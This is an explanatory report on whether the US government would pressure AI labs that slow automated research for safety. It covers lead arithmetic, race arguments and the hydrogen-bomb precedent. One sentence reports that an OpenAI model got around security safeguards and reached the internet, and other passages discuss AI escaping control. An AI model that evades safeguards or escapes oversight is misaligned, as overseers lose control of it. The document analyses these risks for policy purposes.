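# Government national-security pressure on AI labs that want to slow down

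## What a lab's slowdown is, and the ways a state can respond

Frontier labs, the best known of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. During 2026 some of them began to delay part of their work on stronger models because they thought safety work was falling behind, a practice the labs call "pacing". The US government treats the same models as a source of national power and cares about the lead, meaning how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. A lab that chooses to slow down may reduce that lead, and officials may not think the lab should be the one to make that decision.

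### AI research done by AI

The labs worry most about the use of AI to build better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) breaks AI research into four stages. Researchers generate and choose ideas, design an experiment, run it, and analyse the results, which suggests the next idea. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and gathering data. In automated AI research, AI systems carry out some or all of these stages. The automation can range from a model suggesting hypotheses to a person, to teams of artificial researchers doing everything.

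The labs are now somewhere in the middle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

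OpenAI's figures look similar. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The agents' performance is uneven, though. By November they finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but they failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

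If the stages form a loop, so that AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction, the result is recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, labs have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no person intervening or understanding what was going on. Amodei calls that "full RSI" and says AI cannot do it yet.

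### Why keeping people in charge costs time

Human oversight of research means that people decide what to try, check the results and approve each important step. Chan and colleagues define it as requiring that the overseer understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Automation makes both harder. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people did, so there is more to check, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. AI can also help with the checking, since agents leave extensive logs that other models can read. Chan and colleagues leave open which effect will be larger.

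Human approval limits how much research can speed up because, under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that does not get faster limits the speedup of the whole. If people's work takes a share *s* of the original time and machines do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). Suppose human approval takes a tenth of the original time. Machines that are ten times faster at everything else then make research about five times faster, and machines a hundred times faster make it about nine times faster. The speedup can't exceed ten times, however fast the machines are. A lab that drops approval doesn't have this limit. Anthropic has already run into this effect and names human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work.

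How much human review slows a lab depends partly on computing power. If a lab spends most of its time waiting for chips to finish large experiments, a day of review adds little delay, because the next experiment could not have started anyway. How far chips limit automated research is still disputed.

The other is that people can approve work they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. It also reports that Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. That definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues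 want independent auditors to question staff about their own projects, without AI help, and to stop a project if nobody on it can explain it. A lab could require human approval at every step and lose almost no speed if nobody read what they approved. Useful oversight takes longer, and that delay might bring a lab into conflict with its government.

### Four decisions that people call a slowdown

People use the word "slowdown" for at least four different decisions, and a government has very different reasons to mind each of them.

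A lab can delay a release. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and it did not make the model generally available. Withholding the model did not slow Anthropic's research. In March, before the public had heard of Mythos, Anthropic had polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent guessed that an early version let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even so, a lab that withholds a model from customers but keeps using it in-house may be extending its lead.

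A lab can refuse to allow certain uses of its models. Early in 2026, Anthropic rejected terms the US government wanted for using its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts the bitter legal dispute that followed. The dispute was about what the government could do with existing models, not how fast Anthropic built new ones.

Slowing the research itself, by contrast, delays the lab's next model. Anthropic slowed its research a little in November 2026, when it postponed the main training run of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

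How much such a step delays AI progress depends on what the lab does in the meantime. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds a 60-day wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and finds that it delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use the same forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other.

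Finally, a lab or its staff can ask for rules that slow everyone. In July 2026 the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories gave their reason: each company, and each country, is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that binds all the competitors leaves their order unchanged. (A rule that binds only American labs does nothing of the kind where China is concerned, and a government could object to it just as it would to one lab's own decision.)

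A lab often makes these decisions at the same time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combines proposals for federal law with steps Anthropic is taking by itself, and rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But slowing research alone is the decision that puts a national lead at risk, so it matters most here.

### The test case

Suppose a leading American lab lets its AI systems propose experiments, write the code and draft the analysis, but requires a person who understands the work to approve each research step before the next begins. Chinese labs let their AI systems move from step to step without human approval. The American lab starts ahead, and the US government knows what both sides are doing. Would the government let the lab keep requiring approval?

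Some scientists support the American half of this. At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western researchers declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

How urgent the case is for a government depends on two numbers. The first is the American lead, *L*, measured in months of progress at the American lab's own pace. The second is *r*, how many times faster the Chinese labs move. They catch up after *L* / (*r* − 1) months, so a six-month lead lasts a year if *r* is 1.5 and three months if *r* is 3. If *r* is one or less, perhaps because the Chinese labs have too few chips to make use of their automation, they never catch up and officials have little reason to object.

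No lab is in this position today. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause, which is much looser control than approving each step. Bodkin and colleagues describe labs moving away from human code review altogether. The slowdowns of 2026 were therefore much milder than the one in the test case, and a government that tolerated them might still object to that one.

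### What a government can do about it

A state's possible responses range from doing nothing to taking over the lab. The table lists them in order of force, with the evidence that would show that each had occurred.

| Response | What the government does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lab alone | Officials know about the slowdown and change nothing | The lab's contracts, permissions and access to officials stay as they were after it announces the slowdown |
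| Urge speed | Officials ask for faster work and attach no penalty | Speeches, strategy papers or private messages that call for a faster pace |
| Withhold help | Officials refuse something the lab needs in order to slow down alongside its rivals | A specific request, then a refusal or a long silence |
| Penalize through contracts | Agencies cancel purchases or shut the lab out of new ones | Cancellations or exclusions that officials link to the slowdown |
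| Order by law | The government issues a binding order to work faster or to drop a safeguard | A signed order that cites a legal power and carries a penalty for refusal |
| Take control | The government owns the lab or directs its work | Officials, rather than the lab's managers, decide which research goes ahead |

Withholding help is the easiest of these to overlook, because nothing visibly happens. Competition law generally forbids rival companies to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact between labs to slow their research could look like such an agreement. The government could offer antitrust relief, meaning an exemption or at least an assurance that it won't sue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that some useful forms of coordination between labs are "legally challenging, and will require government support". An administration can keep the labs racing without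 ordering them to, by never granting that support.

A company that loses its government contracts can accept the loss and stay slow, but one that defies a legal order breaks the law, so only the order is compulsion. Anthropic faced both kinds of pressure in a dispute in early 2026. Agencies cancelled contracts, and according to the company's legal complaint, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defence orders priority and direct some industrial output. Because the dispute was about permitted uses, it shows which tools officials will use when a lab refuses them something, but not whether they would use them against a lab that slowed down.

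The line between an order and a takeover is less clear. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government could in effect end frontier training outside its own project by buying up or commandeering enough computing power, without nationalizing a company. It adds that lawyers disagree about how much the Defense Production Act would allow without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

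Motive is hard to establish at every level. Agencies cancel contracts for many reasons, and officials who say nothing about a slowdown may approve of it or may not have noticed it. Pressure can also leave no evidence, as when a lab expects trouble from the government and decides not to slow down.

### National security as a reason to hold back

Much of the American debate has treated national security as a reason to go faster, although it isn't always one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", and finds that the big AI companies adopted the same language when the government asked them for advice on its AI plans.

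National security can also be a reason to slow AI development. A model that can break into widely used software is a weapon for whoever holds it, which could be a criminal customer or a foreign spy who has stolen a copy. A model that its makers can't control is a danger to the country that built it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects such risks to grow and thinks governments may eventually decide to restrain AI development because of them. He worries that by then they may no longer be able to.

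Washington has already acted on this reasoning at least once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the Trump administration's new role as the industry's gatekeeper to the disclosure of Mythos in April 2026. The commentator Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Both measures controlled who could use a finished model. They are weak evidence that Washington would accept slower research, because an official can want a dangerous model locked away and still want its successor as soon as possible.

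## The national-security argument against slowing down alone

An official who wants a lab to drop human approval doesn't have to think the approval is useless. The official only has to think that a careful lab which falls behind China is worse for the country than a less careful one which stays ahead. That view rests on five premises:

1. Automated research can turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to let one state impose its will on others.
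2. The rival will automate its research whatever the American lab does.
3. Human oversight costs enough speed to lose the lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the added risk of losing control of AI.
5. Pressure from the state would in fact produce useful speed.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. But they aren't independent. A short lead would be decisive only if AI improved quickly, and faster improvement would make AI harder to control.

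The best-known case for speed is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its chapter on the race with China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, supports most of these premises, and much of the later writing on both sides responds to it.

### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human, who could get through a century of military technology in less than a decade. To show what a technological lead does, he uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If research speeds up as much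 as he expects, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as great an advantage as those decades did. In a very fast intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI at a growing rate), he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because it would separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so the comparison works only if superintelligence can also defeat a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to disable them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

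The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. He argues that a nuclear state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. This seriously weakens the Gulf War example, because the coalition won with equipment it had already built and delivered. A country whose best model is three months ahead doesn't have weapons that are three months ahead, let alone thirty years. Aschenbrenner answers that some attacks need no factories, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opposing army before anyone had built a drone.

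In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brings a sudden leap in military capability and also undermines nuclear deterrence. If the improvement is gradual, rivals either keep up with their own projects or see the danger coming and interfere. Katzke and Futerman accept both conditions for the sake of argument and then ask what else would follow from them.

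Nobody can test this premise yet because it concerns systems that don't exist, but officials may still act on it. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis. The idea has also found some support within the labs. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei calls on a coalition of democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority".

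### Whether the rival automates regardless

Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understand what is at stake. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so he thinks it could build larger data centres faster. Its domestic AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, but he thought a determined state could pay the difference. He also thinks China could steal the algorithms, and that if Chinese labs were willing to take less care than American ones, they could go through the intelligence explosion faster and reach superintelligence first, even if they had started from a stolen model.

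In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Even if they were right, this doesn't weaken the premise much, because a Chinese lab can automate its research for the same commercial reasons as an American one, without any national plan. But commercial motives alone don't establish the premise, which requires that the Chinese pace not depend on what American labs do.

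An American slowdown might lead China to slow down too, for two reasons. First, Chinese leaders might race only if they fear that the Americans are racing. In that case, speeding up American development would start a race that could have been avoided. Second, American labs and agencies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that only copied would always trail the leader and would have to slow down when the leader did.

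The evidence on copying is thin. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary in the Chinese press, 佘 (2026) describes a lull of more than two months in major Chinese releases after the American labs strengthened their defences against distillation. Critics took the lull as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had already said that its Kimi K3 owed its gains to an original architecture, and in October it released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite the new defences. 佘 counts that release as a counterexample, but it is only a partial one, because a lab can keep using outputs it collected before the defences were strengthened.

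A Chinese lab that stole a model able to do research by itself would no longer need an American leader to follow. Only better security would prevent the theft, whether American labs slowed down or sped up.

The premise is therefore too strong. A government can reasonably plan on Chinese labs automating their research, but it has much less reason to assume they would do so just as fast if the leader slowed down.

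### How long a lead lasts

Most published estimates of the gap compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and are mostly Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

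That figure depends on when the lag is measured. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights, and it grows daily until the next strong Chinese release. The lag was 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot started selling access to the model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The measured gap also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap in general capability at four months over the first part of 2026. The gap in hacking is wider. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed frontier models from six to seven months before. Three months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two older Chinese models were four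 to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An older comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. This may be because developers, knowingly or not, tune their models to questions they can see. If so, estimates from public benchmarks understate the American lead.

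None of these figures covers unreleased models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic did use Mythos in-house before announcing it. Chinese labs may have private models too. The estimates also compare single models, but a race in automated research depends on how many copies each side can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Officials should therefore treat "three months" as a rough estimate of the gap between released models, not as a measure of how fast either country could move.

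Three months is still a useful figure for estimating what a lab would lose by slowing down. Because both sides may change speed, the lead is measured in months of progress at the pace both kept before, which is set to 1. If the American lab then moves at pace *a* and its rival at a faster pace *b*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (*b* − *a*) months.

| American lab's pace | Rival's pace | How long a three-month lead lasts |
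|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 months |
| 1 | 2 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months |
| 5.3 | 10 | 19 days |

A lab that keeps its pace while a rival automates can lose its lead faster than one that halves its pace against a rival that hasn't automated. A three-month lead lasts six months if the lab drops to half its rival's pace, but only three if the lab's pace stays the same and the rival's doubles.

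As long as the rival's pace stays the same, the lead also limits how much a lab can delay without falling behind. A lab that is three months ahead can lose three months in total, either by stopping for three months or by working at three quarters of its normal speed for a year.

### What oversight costs

The slowdowns of 2026 used very little of that budget. Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks but continued its other research. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Keeping up that wait throughout the period of fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar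 work by about four.

In the same model, a longer wait of 60 to 90 days delays the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If only American labs waited that long, the delay would more than erase a three-month lead.

Requiring human approval of every research step could shrink the American lead even faster, as the last row of the table shows. If approval takes a tenth of the original research time and machines do the rest ten times as fast, the American lab moves 5.3 times as fast as before. Chinese labs that also automate approval, with the same speedup, move ten times as fast. A lead worth three months of progress at the original pace would then last about 19 days.

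This calculation is unfavorable to the American lab because it assumes that Chinese labs have enough chips to do research ten times faster. If both sides spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, the Chinese labs gain less from dropping human approval and the American lab loses less by keeping it. This is more likely because China has a much smaller share of computing power. The premise is probably true of strict step-by-step approval if chips are plentiful, but probably false of anything an American lab has done.

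Aschenbrenner values a long lead because it gives a country room to "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance of safety, or by moving a large share of computing power from capabilities to alignment research. But he had in mind a lead of about two years. With two months, he writes, "we have no margin at all for safety". Raschka's 93 days are much closer to two months than to two years, so by Aschenbrenner's reasoning the United States' lead may be too short for the delay he thinks it might need.

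### Which loss is worse

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence even though doing so might kill everyone. In their example, the United States is about to develop it and estimates a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because 10% is the lower risk.

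The result is sensitive to the probabilities and to the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. If haste raises the chance of losing control to 25%, the same state holds back. Now suppose Chinese success would always mean dominance and never loss of control, and count dominance as a loss of 1 and loss of control as a loss of *k*. The expected loss is then 0.1*k* from building and 0.2 from holding back, so a state that thinks loss of control is more than twice as bad as dominance should not build. The physicist Arthur Compton put the ratio much higher. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

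A lab that wants to keep human approval would still build AI, only more slowly, so a government should compare how much approval reduces the risk of losing control with how much it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. If, for illustration, approval cut the first risk by four percentage points and raised the second by three, the slower lab would be the better choice, even for a government that considers the two disasters equally bad. Expert opinion doesn't provide the real figures. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but that result doesn't show how much a given safeguard helps.

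*The Manhattan Trap* raises the more basic objection that the reasons for racing are also reasons to fear the race. A short lead is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, and the faster it improves, the less time there is to develop ways of controlling it. Methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on the next. A system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. If AI improves slowly enough for people to keep up, rivals keep up too, no one gets a decisive advantage, and a few months' delay does the country little harm. So it's hard to believe both that a few months could decide everything and that haste adds only a modest risk.

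Katzke and Futerman also warn of a danger inside the winning country. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals. Those who want America to win usually want to protect liberal democracy, which a hurried, secret project might end.

From these dangers they conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. A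 treaty could therefore work even if inspection were far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The conclusion depends on the payoff of 2 that Katzke and Futerman assign to winning alone. They set it low because they expect war, loss of control and concentrated power along the way. An official who doubts those dangers has no reason to accept that figure. If the official believes that a lone American victory would be safe and would secure the free world, winning alone might be worth 12. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Aschenbrenner's view is closer to this official's.

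*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States and China should slow down together, so it also gives less support to a lab that slows down alone than it first appears to. In a trust dilemma, the side that holds back while the other races gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. An official could accept the whole argument and still press an American lab to keep up until China agreed to stop.

### Whether pressure would buy useful speed

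If a government presses a lab to drop human approval and the lab complies, the extra speed is useful only if it widens the lead. If Chinese labs speed up just as much, the American lead stays the same when measured in months of progress at the old pace, but there is less time to react. If both sides doubled their pace, a three-month lead would last only six weeks. If Chinese spies can copy the results, the American effort speeds up both countries. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.

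They see a trap in better secrecy too. A rival that can still spy on the project keeps pace, while one that can't may attack because it expects to fall hopelessly behind. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. Hiding the project could also prevent an attack, but large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

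*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to respond to a state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States can already disrupt an AI project that threatens them, for instance by cyberattack, and a bid for dominance gives them a reason to do it. A state that knows this may decide not to make the bid. The paper insists that this is a description of deterrence, not a call for attacks. If it is right, a government that visibly rushed its labs might have its data centres damaged and fail to extend its lead.

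The reliability of this deterrence is doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it could slow AI progress on both sides but not stop it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If projects became well protected against cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that the arrangement needs security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt each other's projects. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants would prevent this monitoring and disruption.

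Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. A government would also be most eager to push its labs to move faster at that point.

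Government pressure to go faster might also lead researchers in the lab to object, and some of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might leave. But a state also has powers that a company lacks. It can help guard a lab against foreign intelligence services and clear the way for new power supplies. Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand in 2024 was to tighten security at the labs before China stole their key algorithms. Measures like these protect or lengthen a lead and leave human approval in place. A government worried about China has good reason to press for them first, which makes this premise the weakest of the five.

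### Slowing down without losing

The AI Futures Project accepts that losing to China would be very bad but still wants to slow down. Lifland writes that it would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. It should then proceed "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while the United States also looks for ways to slow China down.

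The reason for seeking a deal is that the American lead is too short for a lab to slow down alone. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small. Amodei is more hopeful and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of three months is too short for that as well. On both estimates, the lab would lose its lead before it finished the safety work unless its rivals slowed down too.

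Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the agreement with a secret crash programme, and would fear that the other was about to do the same. He contrasts this with 1980s arms control, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He does want an eventual deal with China, but only once America is clearly going to win and can offer to share the benefits and stay out of China's affairs.

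Katzke and Futerman reply that a crash programme would be hard to keep secret because, for now, training a superintelligence would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. According to research they cite, arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country's military secrets. That would probably doom any treaty on AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined. They think a ban on superintelligence projects alone would be easier to inspect, as long as such projects are separate from ordinary AI work. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far fewer chips. Research automation makes these projects even harder to separate from ordinary work, because the same agents and data centres can switch from day to day between product work and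 developing the next generation of models.

A pause before an agreement also uses up part of the lead. If the United States had a three-month lead and China kept working at ordinary pace, the United States could stop for two months to negotiate and still be one month ahead. If the talks failed and it wanted to stay ahead for another year, its labs would have to average at least 92% of the Chinese pace. That would allow waiting periods and some careful review, but strict approval of each step would be possible only if it took very little time. If American policy could also cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, the labs could slow to about 67% of ordinary pace and keep the lead that year.

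## Earlier races in which governments overrode or accepted caution

American leaders heard versions of this argument throughout the Cold War, when many of them expected to fight the Soviet Union, and they sometimes chose caution anyway. President Truman overrode advice against building the hydrogen bomb, but Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests, Nixon gave up biological weapons, and Congress refused to pay for a supersonic airliner that other countries were already building.

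### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years. The physicist Herbert York (1975) writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that officials and members of Congress were shocked anyway, because many had forgotten the estimate or never known it. Some wanted to respond by developing the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

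The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired their meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme.

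Six of the eight committee members present wanted an unconditional promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", doubted that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if it did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and expected that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke it. In the same report, the committee also called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and proposed ways to produce more bomb material.

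The five AEC commissioners split three to two over the hydrogen bomb, and their chairman, Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman both sides' views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal and two colleagues opposed the bomb, although they judged in the joint memorandum that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret arms-control talks and build the bomb if the talks failed. Dean wrote that renouncing it would give Moscow "a potential monopoly". Henry Smyth, who sided with Lilienthal, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

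*Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how the opponents lost. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that if Russia got the Super first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable". By January they saw no need for a crash programme, but they wanted to find out at once whether the bomb would work and to start planning production. Oppenheimer's committee could not reply to the Joint Chiefs because Truman treated the Chiefs' paper as confidential advice, which the AEC could not pass on. Then the story reached the newspapers. Hewlett and Duncan write that by the time the secretaries of state and defence met Lilienthal to draft a recommendation, they were merely preparing a record for "the only decision possible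 under the circumstances".

Truman announced the decision the same day, 31 January 1950. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he cited his duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor and said that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Smyth told Congress in January that the three months of debate had not seriously delayed work on the Super.

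The supporters of the hydrogen bomb were right about what the Soviet Union could do. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, traces Soviet studies back to 1945 in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. He writes that the studies became official in June 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs had handed over American design documents. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. It had 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, according to Wellerstein and Geist (2017) in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, which some advisers had wrongly doubted would happen within a decade.

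But the American decision does appear to have influenced the Soviet programme. By mid-1949 Soviet officials had recommendations for organizing work on a superbomb, but they held off until Truman's announcement, as Goncharov recounts in *The Race Accelerates*. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing the hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its development. This sequence is good evidence that the American decision affected the timing, but much weaker evidence that an American renunciation would have stopped the Soviet bomb, since the scientists were already at work and Stalin could have given the order later.

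York estimated how the United States would have fared if it had followed Oppenheimer's advice and the Soviet Union had not shown the same restraint. The United States actually tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union had anything similar. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet bomb would still have arrived in November 1955, and the Americans, alarmed by the Soviet test of 1953, would have had theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. York thought it much more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come years later, because Soviet physicists would have had no American explosion to show them that a better design existed.

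Soviet records support only part of this. Goncharov confirms that news of a huge American test in March 1954 spurred Soviet physicists, and that they found the crucial idea that March and April. But they had begun looking for such a design in 1952, before the first big American test, so the delay might have been shorter than York supposed. His other argument doesn't depend on that delay. He writes that a few months' difference in the date of the first test would have meant little, because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes a long time and America could produce more weapons. Meanwhile, America would have had its atomic bombs, including one of 500 kilotons.

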